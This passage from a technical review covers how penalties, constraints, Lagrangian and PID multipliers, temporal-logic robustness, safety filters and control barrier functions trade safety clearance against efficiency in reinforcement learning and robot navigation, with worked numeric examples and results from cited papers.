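|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mm | 1.5 | 46.5 mm (fitted) | 46.5 mm | 0.581 m | 89.8% |
| 40 mm | 1.5 | 31.6 mm | 25.3 mm | 0.522 m | 53.2% |
| 60 mm | 1.5 | 41.2 mm | 36.8 mm | 0.528 m | 81.8% |
| 100 mm | 1.5 | 47.7 mm | 56.5 mm | 0.600 m | 84.2% |
| 80 mm | 0.75 | 13.0 mm | 25.0 mm | 0.515 m | 51.8% |
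| 80 mm | 3.0 | 63.3 mm | 67.8 mm | 0.764 m | 54.4% |

The predicted clearances differ from the measured ones by 4 to 12 mm. They rank the settings correctly, although the two smallest measured clearances are nearly equal and the formula predicts a 19 mm gap between them. As predicted, every average clearance stays below the radius D. The formula also predicts that clearance levels off between radii of 80 and 100 mm, but the measured clearance kept rising. None of these radii was large enough to test the warning about zones that are too wide, so only the algebra supports it.

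In the last row of the table, where the weight is doubled to 3, the arm almost never touched a pillar, but three of the ten policies never learned to reach the goal. The formula doesn't account for this failure because it gives the best clearance for an agent that has already found its best policy. A learning agent first has to find the route around the penalty, and a strong penalty can keep it from doing so.

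### What the margin cost

Even the default penalty made the average path about 19% longer, at 0.57 m instead of 0.48 m, and at the end of training the arm reached 93.5% of goals instead of 99.0%. The missed goals were mostly at the far edge of the goal region, for reasons Hao did not establish. With each of two other learning algorithms, two of 20 policies failed to reach most goals, so the policies without the penalty had the higher safe success rate at the training radius, at 99.2% against 85.5% with one algorithm and 100% against 88.7% with the other. The policies with the penalty had the higher rate at every larger radius.

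Hao describes the margin as a conservatism that has a drawback. Whether it is excessive depends on whether the pillars will ever be thicker than they were in training. If they never are, the longer path has almost no benefit visible in the final success rates. The penalty did make training safer, however. Half of the policies trained with it had stopped colliding for good by 15,000 training steps, when Hao first checked, whereas the median without it was 127,500 steps.

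The experiment covers one simulated task with a fixed layout and a fixed margin. A policy trained this way takes the same path whether the pillars are thick or thin, and by the largest pillar radius, collisions had returned in 5.3% of episodes. A conventional potential-field planner with access to the pillars' positions and size kept about 49 mm of clearance at every radius and never collided, but its paths were more than twice as long.

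The treatment of collisions probably exaggerates the contrast. The arm can pass through a pillar for a penalty of 0.2 per step, so a policy without the local penalty has little reason to avoid one. A real arm would stop or break something. Hao let the arm pass through because, in preliminary runs, ending the episode on contact made those policies collide in every training episode, which would have left nothing to compare. Hao also did not compare either form with methods that constrain expected cost, or test whether varying the pillar radius during training might produce a margin without any local penalty.

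### Penalizing speed near obstacles

A drone experiment gives some independent support for the pattern of gains appearing only outside the training conditions. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) uses a quadratic penalty that begins one metre from an obstacle and is multiplied by the speed at which the drone approaches it. The weight w in the formula is therefore zero when the drone hovers beside a wall or flies parallel to it, so this term requires no clearance in those cases.

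*ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) added a penalty on speed in any direction to this reward. The penalty equals the speed itself within a chosen distance of an obstacle, and beyond that it shrinks by a factor of e for every further half metre. A drone can reduce it by slowing down or by moving away. At a fixed speed and a fixed detour cost, doubling the weight of such an exponential penalty adds about 0.35 m to the best clearance, provided the clearance is already beyond the chosen distance. The log barrier responds more strongly, since doubling its weight doubles the best clearance.

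On scenes like those used in training, the speed penalty made no measurable difference, and policies with and without it both reached about 99% of goals. On four kinds of unfamiliar scene, with the same range of commanded speeds, Azad and colleagues found that the penalty cut collisions from 8.4% to 2.6% over 512 paired flights. The drone with the penalty also flew faster, at 2.73 m/s against 2.04 m/s, so the comparison does not fully isolate the penalty's effect, although extra speed would normally lead to more collisions.

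The benefit disappeared when obstacles crossed the drone's path. At 1 m/s the penalty was associated with fewer collisions, at 2 m/s with more, and at 5 m/s both policies crashed in over 60% of flights. The penalty depends on where an obstacle is, not where it is heading, and slowing down may be the wrong response to an obstacle about to hit the drone.

### Maximizing the worst-case margin

One branch of robotics regularly uses distance bonuses, under the name "robustness". Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements with deadlines, such as "always stay clear of the person, and reach the shelf within 20 seconds". *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rules for turning such a requirement into a number, its robustness. Each basic condition has a margin, such as the distance to the edge of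 an obstacle, that is positive when the condition holds. A requirement built with "and" or "always" takes the smallest margin among its parts, and one built with "or" or "eventually" takes the largest.

For "always stay clear of the person", robustness is the clearance at the closest moment of the whole plan. Maximizing it therefore applies a distance bonus once, at that moment, instead of at every step, so the robot gains nothing by spending extra time waiting two metres away. But the bonus still has no built-in radius beyond which it stops increasing.

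Pries, Verhagen and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization*, minimize the cost of a trajectory minus a weight times its robustness. In the simple model this is kd − bd, which gives all or nothing. Real detours are kinder at first. Suppose the robot's direct route leads past a person who stands halfway along it, the route is 2L long, and each metre of path costs c. Swinging out by d at the halfway point makes the path 2√(L² + d²) long, and the best clearance is

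d = bL/√(4c² − b²)

With L = 2 m and c = 1, a bonus of 1 per metre gives a clearance of 1.15 m, and a bonus of 1.9 per metre gives 6.1 m. At 2 per metre there is no best clearance, because moving farther away always increases the robot's net reward. Lower weights give a finite clearance, but near the threshold a 5% increase is enough to make the robot keep moving away without limit.

A bonus can also change where the robot goes. Pries and colleagues gave their planner a choice of three regions to visit, each with its own time window. With no bonus, it took the shortest path, to the nearest region. With a bonus on spatial margin, it went to the largest region, where it could get farthest from the edges. With a bonus on how far the schedule could slip without breaking the requirement, it chose the region farthest from the start because that region had the longest window. All three plans met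 the requirement.

Scoring a plan by its smallest margin usually stops a robustness planner from moving ever farther from a hazard. If the plan must also end inside a goal region one metre wide, the margin for that requirement can never exceed half a metre, so clearance beyond half a metre adds nothing to the score. The objective then rewards the smaller of d, the clearance, and m, the tightest margin elsewhere in the plan. This reward has the same slope as a straight-line local penalty with radius m, although nobody chose that radius.

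In a simulation by Ilyes and colleagues, a robot starts in a gap between two walls, 10 cm from each, and then has to pass a person in the open. The start limits the robustness of every possible plan to 0.1, so the planner cannot distinguish a path that passes far from the person from one that barely clears the required distance. It chose a path that came within 13 cm of the person's edge. When they changed the measure to count only moments still ahead, the planner left 79 cm.

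Three measures were compared in 50 simulations each, with a person who moved at random. The third measure replaces the smallest margin with a kind of average, so every moment of the plan affects its value.

| Measure | Path length | Closest distance to the person | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin, whole history | 6.05 m | 0.24 m | 68% |
| Smallest margin, future only | 7.25 m | 0.27 m | 74% |
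| Average-based margin | 7.62 m | 0.40 m | 72% |

The paths became 20% and 26% longer. The gains in safety are less certain, since the success rates differed by at most three runs in 50 and the closest distances varied widely between runs. The success rates differed more in a second task, in which the robot had to stay inside a moving circle, at 80%, 96% and 98%. However, a plan can score well on the average measure and still come very close to something once, and the robot did steer closer to the walls at the start under this measure.

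Such differences also appear in driving. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares measures on a simulated car that must make way for an ambulance. Under most measures the car swerved right and then returned to its lane, but under one it moved over especially fast, and under another it did not make this manoeuvre.

### Narrow gaps

A narrow gap is a hard test for any clearance term, because the only route through has little clearance. In principle, the exact smallest margin works well here, since it is positive for any route that fits. But it has sharp corners wherever the tightest moment changes, which makes it awkward for planners that follow gradients, so researchers replace it with smooth approximations. These approximations can change how much clearance the planner requires.

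Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, replace the minimum of the margins a₁, a₂, … with

−(1/s) ln(e^(−s·a₁) + e^(−s·a₂) + …)

where s sets how closely the formula follows the true minimum. The result is never above the true minimum, and for m equal margins it is lower by (ln m)/s. Suppose a robot spends three time steps in a gap with a margin of 0.2 and has plenty of room elsewhere. With s = 10 the formula gives about 0.09, and the planner accepts the route. With s = 2 it gives −0.35 or less, and a passable gap looks like a collision.

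In Gilpin and colleagues' simulations, low values of s made the robot reach its targets early and stay there for several extra steps, which leaves room for disturbances. With s = 10, the robot got through a narrow tunnel. They note that an overly conservative measure would have yielded no path there, and they could not find one with the average-based measure either. The average-based measure should have been able to represent the route, so the search may have been the problem. Gilpin and colleagues used a gradient-based optimizer, which can get stuck on a non-smooth objective, whereas Ilyes and colleagues used one that needs no gradients.

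Robustness can also serve as a hard limit. In *SparseMax-∂STL*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) had a planner minimize the effort of a simulated wheeled robot while keeping approximate robustness at or above a set value. They then calculated the exact worst-case margin of each route. One of their measures, sparsemax, considers only moments at or near the worst.

| Approximation | True margin with a limit of 0 | True margin with a limit of 0.2 m |
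|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp, which can overstate the margin | −0.058 m | 0.146 m |
| Log-sum-exp, lowered by its largest possible error | 0.045 m | 0.218 m |
| Generalized mean, which preserves only the sign | Less than 0.001 m | 0.141 m |
| Sparsemax, which never overstates the margin | 0.087 m | 0.248 m |

The simple model predicts a clearance equal to the limit, and these routes match that prediction once each measure's error is included. The generalized mean has the correct sign, so with a limit of zero the robot skimmed the forbidden region. The first measure overstated the margin and let the robot cut almost 6 cm into the region. The two measures that understate the margin left a buffer about as large as their error. The limit did not require this buffer, but it kept the robot outside the region.

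With the 0.2 m limit, the buffers required only 1% and 4% more effort than the unsafe measure. Their drawbacks can be much greater where space is tight. In a second simulation, with a robot arm beside a person, sparsemax understated the margin by 0.17, measured as a fraction of each safety threshold. Damera and colleagues point out that it would therefore reject any plan with a true margin smaller than this, even if no better plan exists.

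## How large must a penalty be, and can training set it?

Whether each weight in the last section was large enough depended on k, the score the robot loses for each extra metre of clearance. Designers rarely know k, so they have to guess a weight, calculate one large enough for any task, or let training find it.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a chain of four states. One action takes the agent from the start straight into an unsafe state, which ends the episode. The other takes it to a middle state and then to a safe goal, and the agent loses 1 point for each of the two steps. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the agent goes there, because it loses 1 point instead of 2. At a penalty of 2, the routes tie. Any penalty above 2 makes the safe route best, so a penalty of 200 gives the same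 best policy as a penalty of 2.1.

They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the task rewards. "As safe as possible" means that no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state, though that probability may not be zero. A penalty is certainly large enough if it exceeds

(highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter ÷ controllability

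The rewards are the most and the least the agent can earn in one ordinary step. The diameter is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. Controllability is the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of a safe ending. In the chain, rewards lie between −1 and 0 and the diameter is 2. Controllability is 1 because the agent's choice fully determines the outcome, so the formula gives 2.

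An agent could gain at most the reward range times the diameter by choosing a riskier policy. The penalty times the added risk has to exceed that gain. If the riskier policy were only 10 percentage points more likely to end badly, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the maximum gain.

The group first presented this formula as the exact threshold and later revised it to a bound. The formula can give a larger penalty than necessary. For example, adding an unnecessary 100-step corridor from the start of the chain to the safe goal raises the diameter to 100, and the formula's penalty with it, although any penalty above 2 still works. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that calculating the exact threshold is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

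An agent can estimate a penalty while it learns the task. In a grid world with lava next to the starting point, a small penalty was enough when every move succeeded. As random slips became more common, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. Failures still rose, because an agent beside lava can slip into it under any policy.

They also used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots work among hazards. In a version where touching a hazard ended the episode, they compared their method with two constrained methods whose cost limit was zero. TRPO-Lagrangian learns a penalty weight, while constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates a new weight at each update and restricts how far the policy can change. Both earned high rewards but failed often. The estimated penalty cut failures sharply but also lowered rewards. When episodes continued after contact,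 the penalty still made training safer, but the agent struggled to earn rewards while avoiding hazards. The theory doesn't cover that case because it assumes that unsafe states end the episode.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, simplifies the estimate. The agent records the lowest and highest state values it has estimated and uses the difference as the penalty. This adds no setting to tune, and the penalty grows automatically if the designer multiplies every reward by ten.

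### When the penalty is too large

In theory, any penalty above the threshold is enough, but a large one can keep a learning agent from finding the safe route, as happened with some of Hao's policies. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a standard learner penalized for breaking constraints did not converge at any tested penalty weight above 1.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) offers an explanation of why an agent can become overcautious. Its agents had to cross a grid containing dangerous water. After early failures, an agent without information about which states were safe gave low values to all of them, including the harmless ones, and settled on an overcautious policy. An agent with this information learned to tell safe states from dangerous ones and found the best route.

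The largest usable penalty weight also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and looked for the largest that kept average reward above 75% of its unpenalized level. That weight was 1 in a small maze-like task called DarkRoom, 10 in two tasks with a simulated car and a running robot, and 30 in two others. Using a weight of 30 in DarkRoom would therefore lose at least a quarter of the unpenalized reward.

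### Exact and smooth penalties

Some penalties, including the straight-line penalty, need only a weight above a finite threshold to enforce a limit exactly. If the designer applies a penalty of w(δ − d) whenever the clearance d is below δ, the robot keeps a clearance of exactly δ at any weight w above k.

This is an exact penalty, meaning it has the same solution as a hard limit. The threshold equals the hard limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is the score the robot would gain per metre if the designer relaxed the limit slightly.

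With a squared penalty, w(δ − d)², the clearance always falls short of δ, as the arm's clearance fell short of the radius in Hao's experiment. The shortfall is k/(2w), and no finite weight removes it. With k = 1, it is 5 cm at a weight of 10 and 5 mm at a weight of 100.

The sharp corner that makes the straight-line penalty exact also makes training harder. *CSPO* points out that one method based on exact penalties relies on large weights, which can amplify errors in estimated gradients. An augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a squared penalty:

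kd + λ(δ − d) + w(δ − d)²

If λ equals k, the multiplier alone balances the detour, and the best clearance is exactly δ for any positive w. The squared term is then needed only to stabilize the search. But a person or a procedure still has to find that value of λ.

### Letting training find the weight

In a constrained Markov decision process, the aim is to maximize expected reward subject to expected cost being at most a set limit. The Lagrangian method searches for a policy that maximizes

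expected reward − λ × (expected cost − limit)

After each round of training it replaces λ with

max(0, λ + K × (measured cost − limit))

where K is a learning rate, so the size of each change depends on the size of the violation or the slack. Researchers also train language models this way, with a measure of harmfulness as the cost.

Suppose the warehouse robot may touch people at most 10 times per thousand deliveries. Without a penalty it makes 40 touches, and each unit of λ lowers the optimal number of touches by 10, down to zero. The correct multiplier is therefore 3. The policy takes time to learn, so in each round it moves only a quarter of the way to the optimal number for the current λ. With K = 0.1, the first ten updates are as follows.

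| Update | Multiplier | Touches per thousand deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 2.4 |

The multiplier λ has the right value after one update, but the robot still makes 32.5 touches, so λ keeps rising. When the robot meets the limit at the sixth update, λ is more than twice as large as it should be. It also falls slowly, because 10 unused touches lower it by only 1. After ten updates, the robot makes 2.4 touches, although the limit allows 10, and it takes unnecessary detours. Eventually λ falls too far, and the robot breaks the limit again at the sixteenth update, reaching 13.6 touches two updates later.

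Capping the multiplier helps. If λ cannot exceed 4 in this example, it is back to 2.7 after ten updates, with 8.5 touches. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses the largest tolerable weight from its sweep as the cap for a multiplier that adapts after deployment. On average, that multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap and then declined slowly. However, if the cap is below the correct multiplier, the limit is unreachable.

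### Steadier multipliers

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized the plain update as integral control, a rule from engineering that responds to the accumulated error. Their PID method adds a proportional term for the current violation and a derivative term for any rise in cost since the last update:

λ = max(0, K_P × violation + K_I × accumulated violation + K_D × rise in cost)

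In the warehouse example, keeping K_I at 0.1 and adding K_P = 0.3 raises λ to 12 at once, and the robot meets the limit one update sooner. Once the robot is below the limit, the proportional term becomes negative and pulls λ down, so λ reaches the correct value of 3 at the tenth update and stays there. The number of touches falls to 3.0 and then rises back towards 10 without passing it. This coefficient happens to suit the example perfectly, which a designer cannot count on in real training.

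Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks with the plain update. Raising K_I eventually removed the oscillations but lowered the final reward, because the multiplier swung between extremes. The proportional term reduced total violation during training in all four tasks they examined closely when K_I was below 0.1, and it kept rewards high over a wide range of settings. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one of the button-pressing tasks.

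They also found that multiplying every reward by 10 had the same effect as dividing all the controller's coefficients by 10. The correct multiplier grows with the rewards, just as the smallest sufficient penalty does. Rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient made training nearly identical for rewards 100 times apart in scale.

Others have had less success with PID. *CSPO* compares it with the plain update (PPO-Lagrangian) and with a new correction that the paper proposes, a squared penalty that acts only while the policy breaks the limit. The penalty is weaker where a small change to the policy alters the cost sharply, to avoid overshooting, and stronger where the cost barely responds. The table shows average reward late in training over five seeds, with the cost in brackets. The cost limit was 25.

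| Task | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier | *CSPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.78 (22.0) | 6.36 (25.1) | 23.79 (23.7) |
| CarGoal | 27.70 (26.8) | 6.23 (24.6) | 27.11 (24.0) |
| PointButton | 9.05 (24.1) | 1.39 (24.0) | 10.15 (24.4) |
| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |

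In the first three tasks, a robot navigates around hazards, and PID earned less than a third of the plain method's reward. In the other three, where the cost penalizes excessive speed, PID matched or exceeded the plain method's reward. The new correction met the cost limit in all six tasks, but its reward was well below PID's on HalfCheetah, where its cost was only 15.5 against a limit of 25. Its strength also needed tuning, to 0.85 for the speed tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks.

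Tuning may explain much of the disagreement about PID, but *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the plain update even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID with several constraints at once and found it relatively stable only within a narrow range of settings.

A changing environment can also amplify the multiplier's own oscillation. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studied conditions that drift back and forth at a rate that does this, and found that PID recovered only a fifth to a quarter of what the plain method lost. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes estimating such disturbances from the changing cost and compensating for them directly.

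### Do constraints beat penalties?

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym and argued for constraints over fixed penalties. They point out that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety, and that a fixed penalty takes no account of harm during training. They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing measured harm further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A constraint's limit is a natural way to specify that point.

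They tested five methods on 18 tasks, with three seeds each. A robot could incur a cost on an average of up to 25 steps per 1,000-step episode. The results below are relative to PPO, an ordinary learning method that received no information about costs.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost over the whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
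| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but gave up most of the reward. PPO-Lagrangian kept the four-legged robot safe but earned a reward of 0.00. CPO kept more of the reward but broke the limit on almost every task. Ray and colleagues attribute these violations to errors in CPO's approximations.

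None of the five methods used a fixed penalty, so these results cannot show that constraints beat penalties. The unconstrained methods gave the agent no reason to avoid hazards. The experiments in *ROSARL* do include a penalty method, which was safer than the constrained methods when contact ended the episode.

In theory, the two approaches are largely equivalent. Once λ has settled at its correct value, the constrained policy also maximizes the reward minus a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost, so a designer who knew that value in advance could have used it from the start.

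The match can fail when the best policy has to mix two behaviours. Suppose the robot can take a short route, with a reward of 100 per delivery and 40 touches per thousand deliveries, or a long one, with a reward of 70 and no touches. Under a limit of 10 touches per thousand deliveries, its best policy is to take the short route on a quarter of its deliveries. The correct multiplier is 0.75, at which every mixture of the two routes has the same penalized value. With a fixed weight slightly below 0.75, the robot always takes the short route, and with one slightly above, it never does.

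This robot meets its limit even though a quarter of its deliveries are as dangerous as before, because the constraint applies only to the average. *Saute RL* measured how much individual episodes can differ from the average in a task where a simulated car drives to goals. The table gives the cost per episode during training.

| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
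|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian limit on the worst episodes | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| *Saute RL* | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

PID had a lower mean than the plain Lagrangian but a worse 99th percentile. The method in the last row gives the policy the episode's remaining cost budget as part of the state. It nearly eliminated high-cost episodes, and its task score was only about 3% below TRPO-Lagrangian's, a small difference compared with the variation between episodes.

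A constraint also produces clearance only if the cost measures clearance. Safety Gym's standard cost counts only unsafe contact, so raising the multiplier is like raising Hao's contact penalty. That penalty barely widened the arm's margin at 25 times its default.

When the cost does depend on distance, the constraint lets the designer choose the clearance without knowing k, which a fixed weight does not. Suppose the cost is (1 − d/D)² with D = 0.5 m, and the limit is 0.0625. The robot meets this limit at a clearance of 0.375 m, and if k = 1 the correct multiplier is 1. If k doubles, the multiplier rises to 2 and the clearance stays at 0.375 m, whereas with a fixed weight of 1 the clearance would fall to 0.25 m. A hard limit also lets the designer choose the clearance without knowing k, but with the constraint the robot has to retrain whenever k changes.

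### Limits near zero

A limit of 25 touches per episode is hardly acceptable for contact with a person, but a limit of zero breaks the multiplier rule. With a limit of zero, the violation equals the cost, which is never negative, so the plain update can raise λ but not lower it.

In the warehouse example, a multiplier λ of 4 is enough to eliminate touches. With a limit of zero, λ reaches 4 at the first update, keeps rising while the policy is still adjusting, and levels off at 16. If random movements by people make a few touches unavoidable, λ never stops rising. Some convergence proofs exclude a limit of zero. *CSPO*, for example, assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

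Examples of violations also become scarce as a policy becomes safer. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe a "safety paradox" in which this scarcity worsens the learner's estimate of which states are safe, and this can make the policy less safe again.

A distance-based cost may ease this problem, because the learner gets information from coming within ten centimetres of someone, even without touching them. The designer can also allow a small positive amount of nearness while aiming for no contact. This lets the multiplier fall, but makes the learner somewhat more cautious.

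### Per-state constraints and safety layers

A constraint on the average uses one multiplier everywhere, but the weight needed for a given clearance differs from place to place. With the earlier distance-based cost and a weight of 1, the robot keeps 0.44 m from people on open floor, where k is 0.5, but only 0.125 m in a crowded aisle, where k is 3. To keep 0.375 m in both places, it would need a weight of 0.5 on open floor and 3 in the aisle. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern more generally, with a uniform weight tending to make policies overcautious in safe regions and leave them unsafe in hazardous ones.

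They impose a constraint on every state and train a neural network to supply each state's multiplier. This can make the oscillations worse. If the multiplier λ overshoots beside a hazard, the network also raises it in similar but safe states nearby. Later, when the policy stops visiting a hazard, training may erase the penalty that kept the policy away. Their remedy combines a squared penalty for the current violation with a regression that moves each state's multiplier towards a calculated target. In their experiments, this improved both safety and reward over earlier methods.

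A safety layer, also called a safety filter, replaces any action it predicts to be unsafe with the closest one it predicts to be safe, much as a control barrier function does with velocities. This can protect the robot as soon as training begins, whereas a multiplier usually rises only after violations have occurred.

How well this works depends largely on the quality of the prediction. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends the most permissive filter that is still safe. On representative tasks from Safety Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor, it reports no violations during training and final performance at least as good as without a filter. But if the estimated safe set is too narrow, the robot cannot take some useful actions. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that restricting a policy to an estimated safe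 set often gave low rewards along with low costs.

A safety layer's task is harder when it has to learn its predictions. In the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, followed by CPO and its relatives, then hierarchical methods, which include safety layers. The hierarchical methods worked only on robots with few moving parts and struggled with a simulated four-legged one. On robot arms, however, they did well on both reward and safety, while Lagrangian methods had difficulty earning rewards.

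A policy trained without a safety filter may also work badly with one added later. It keeps choosing actions that the filter rejects, and the corrections can make the robot's movements jerky. *Safety Filtering While Training* therefore applies the filter during training and penalizes the policy for each correction. This reduced the jerkiness and improved performance with the filter on. The correction penalty has its own weight, which the experiments varied from 0.1 to 100, so designers may still have to tune a penalty even when a system has a hard safety check.

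## Do barrier functions keep an agent safe without needless caution?

Before safety filters, roboticists tried to keep robots clear of obstacles with imaginary forces. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (Khatib, 1986) treated a robot arm as an object in an artificial potential field, in which the goal attracts it and obstacles repel it. Path planners of the time reacted far more slowly than the robots they guided, so Khatib put obstacle avoidance into the fast control loop that drives the motors. That loop ran 225 times a second on a PUMA 560 arm.

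If d is the clearance, an obstacle's repulsive potential is

½K(1/d − 1/d₀)² when d is at most d₀, and zero beyond

Here K sets the strength and d₀ is the radius of influence. The repulsive force is the steepness of this potential:

(K/d²)(1/d − 1/d₀)

The repulsive force grows without limit as the robot approaches the obstacle and fades to zero at a set radius from it. Khatib confined the force to this radius so that obstacles would not disturb a robot elsewhere in the room, and he based the radius on the robot's speed and braking ability. The attraction to the goal is proportional to the robot's distance from it. In the simplest version, the robot adds the two forces and uses the sum as its velocity.

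### Traps and oscillations

The two forces can cancel before the robot reaches its goal. Suppose K is 1, the radius is 1 m and the attraction is 1 per metre. If the warehouse robot is half a metre from a wall and its goal is 4 m ahead, beyond the wall, both forces equal 4 and the robot stops. A sideways nudge doesn't free it, because the attraction pulls it back to the same spot. If the obstacle were a person instead of a wall, a nudge would send the robot around them, because the repulsion would then also push it sideways. Khatib acknowledged these stopping points, called local minima, and relied on a higher-level planner to escape them.

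The field can also keep the robot from reaching a safe goal. With the same settings, suppose the shelf is half a metre from a person and the robot approaches from the side away from the person. As the robot nears the shelf, the attraction to the shelf shrinks and the repulsion from the person grows, so the robot stops 32 cm short.

In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) ran a similar method on CARMEL, a 125 kg wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. They switched off its distance sensors and entered the obstacles into its map by hand, so sensor noise cannot explain the results. When the robot drove beside a wall, a break in the wall made it weave from side to side. The robot adjusted smoothly where a wall jutted into a wide corridor, but in a narrow corridor it began to swing between the walls and eventually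 crashed. They add that a robot may turn away from a door it could fit through, because the repulsion from the two door posts adds up to a push straight back from the opening.

The swings come from delay. By the time the robot has finished turning away from one wall, it is already too close to the other. In Koren and Borenstein's analysis, higher speed, slower steering and longer gaps between updates all make oscillation more likely. With a force that falls with the square of distance, doubling the speed raises the minimum corridor width by about 26%. They point out that the problem is easy to miss in simulations and with slow robots, and they gave up potential fields.

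### Limiting the approach instead

A control barrier function replaces the push with a speed limit. If h is the clearance, the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The barrier condition limits a robot's speed toward an obstacle to αh, where h is its clearance and α is a positive constant. A robot that always approaches at this limit still has e^(−αt) times its original clearance after t seconds, which is never zero. Near a single obstacle, a filter that enforces the condition reduces the part of the intended velocity that points at the obstacle to αh if it is higher, and leaves the sideways part unchanged.

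If the robot heads straight for a wall at 1 m/s, it starts to slow when αh falls to 1 m/s, so a larger α lets it brake later.

| α (per second) | Starts to slow at | Hardest braking | Time from 5 m to 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 m | 0.2 m/s² | 19.6 s |
| 1 | 1 m | 1 m/s² | 6.3 s |
| 5 | 0.2 m | 5 m/s² | 4.9 s |

At full speed the trip would also take 4.9 seconds, so an α of 5 adds almost no delay, while an α of 0.2 makes the trip four times as long.

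The condition limits only how fast the robot approaches the wall, so the filter does not intervene when the robot stands close to the wall, drives along it or backs away, whereas a potential field pushes the robot in all three cases. In the shelf example, the robot's intended speed, d − 0.5, is always below the limit of d set by a filter with an α of 1, so the filter never intervenes and the robot reaches the shelf.

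Li and Sun (2024) express this difference mathematically in *A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields and Safety Filters*. Under an added assumption, they derive Khatib's controller from a barrier filter with a tightened condition. An ordinary barrier condition lets the repulsive potential rise at a limited rate, so the robot may come closer. The tightened condition requires the potential to fall at a rate at least equal to the square of the repulsive force, so the robot must retreat.

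### Two obstacles and a drone

Singletary and colleagues proved that a designer can turn any repulsive potential U of Khatib's general kind into a control barrier function:

h = 1/(1 + U) − δ

Since U is infinite at the obstacle, the fraction is zero there, and it rises to 1 outside the radius of influence. Subtracting the small number δ moves the edge of the safe set slightly away from the obstacle. With K = 1, a radius of 1 m and δ = 0.001, the edge is 2.2 cm away. U still has a slope there, which the filter can use to determine which direction is safer. Some barrier functions, however, don't come from a potential field.

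The attraction then only sets the intended velocity, which the filter corrects where necessary. In a simulation, the robot moved closer to obstacles with this combination than with the original field, with fewer oscillations and a quicker return to its path.

Another comparison used plain versions of the potential field and the barrier filter. A simulated robot had to travel from (0, 0) to (3, 5), in metres, while staying at least half a metre from the points (1, 2) and (2.5, 3). The potential field worked well with a radius of influence of 1 m or 0.25 m, but the robot got stuck in a local minimum at 0.5 m and began to oscillate at 0.1 m. A designer who found the robot stuck at 0.5 m could therefore fix the problem by either increasing or decreasing the radius, but could not easily predict by how much. With the barrier filter, the robot reached the goal without oscillating at every α tested.

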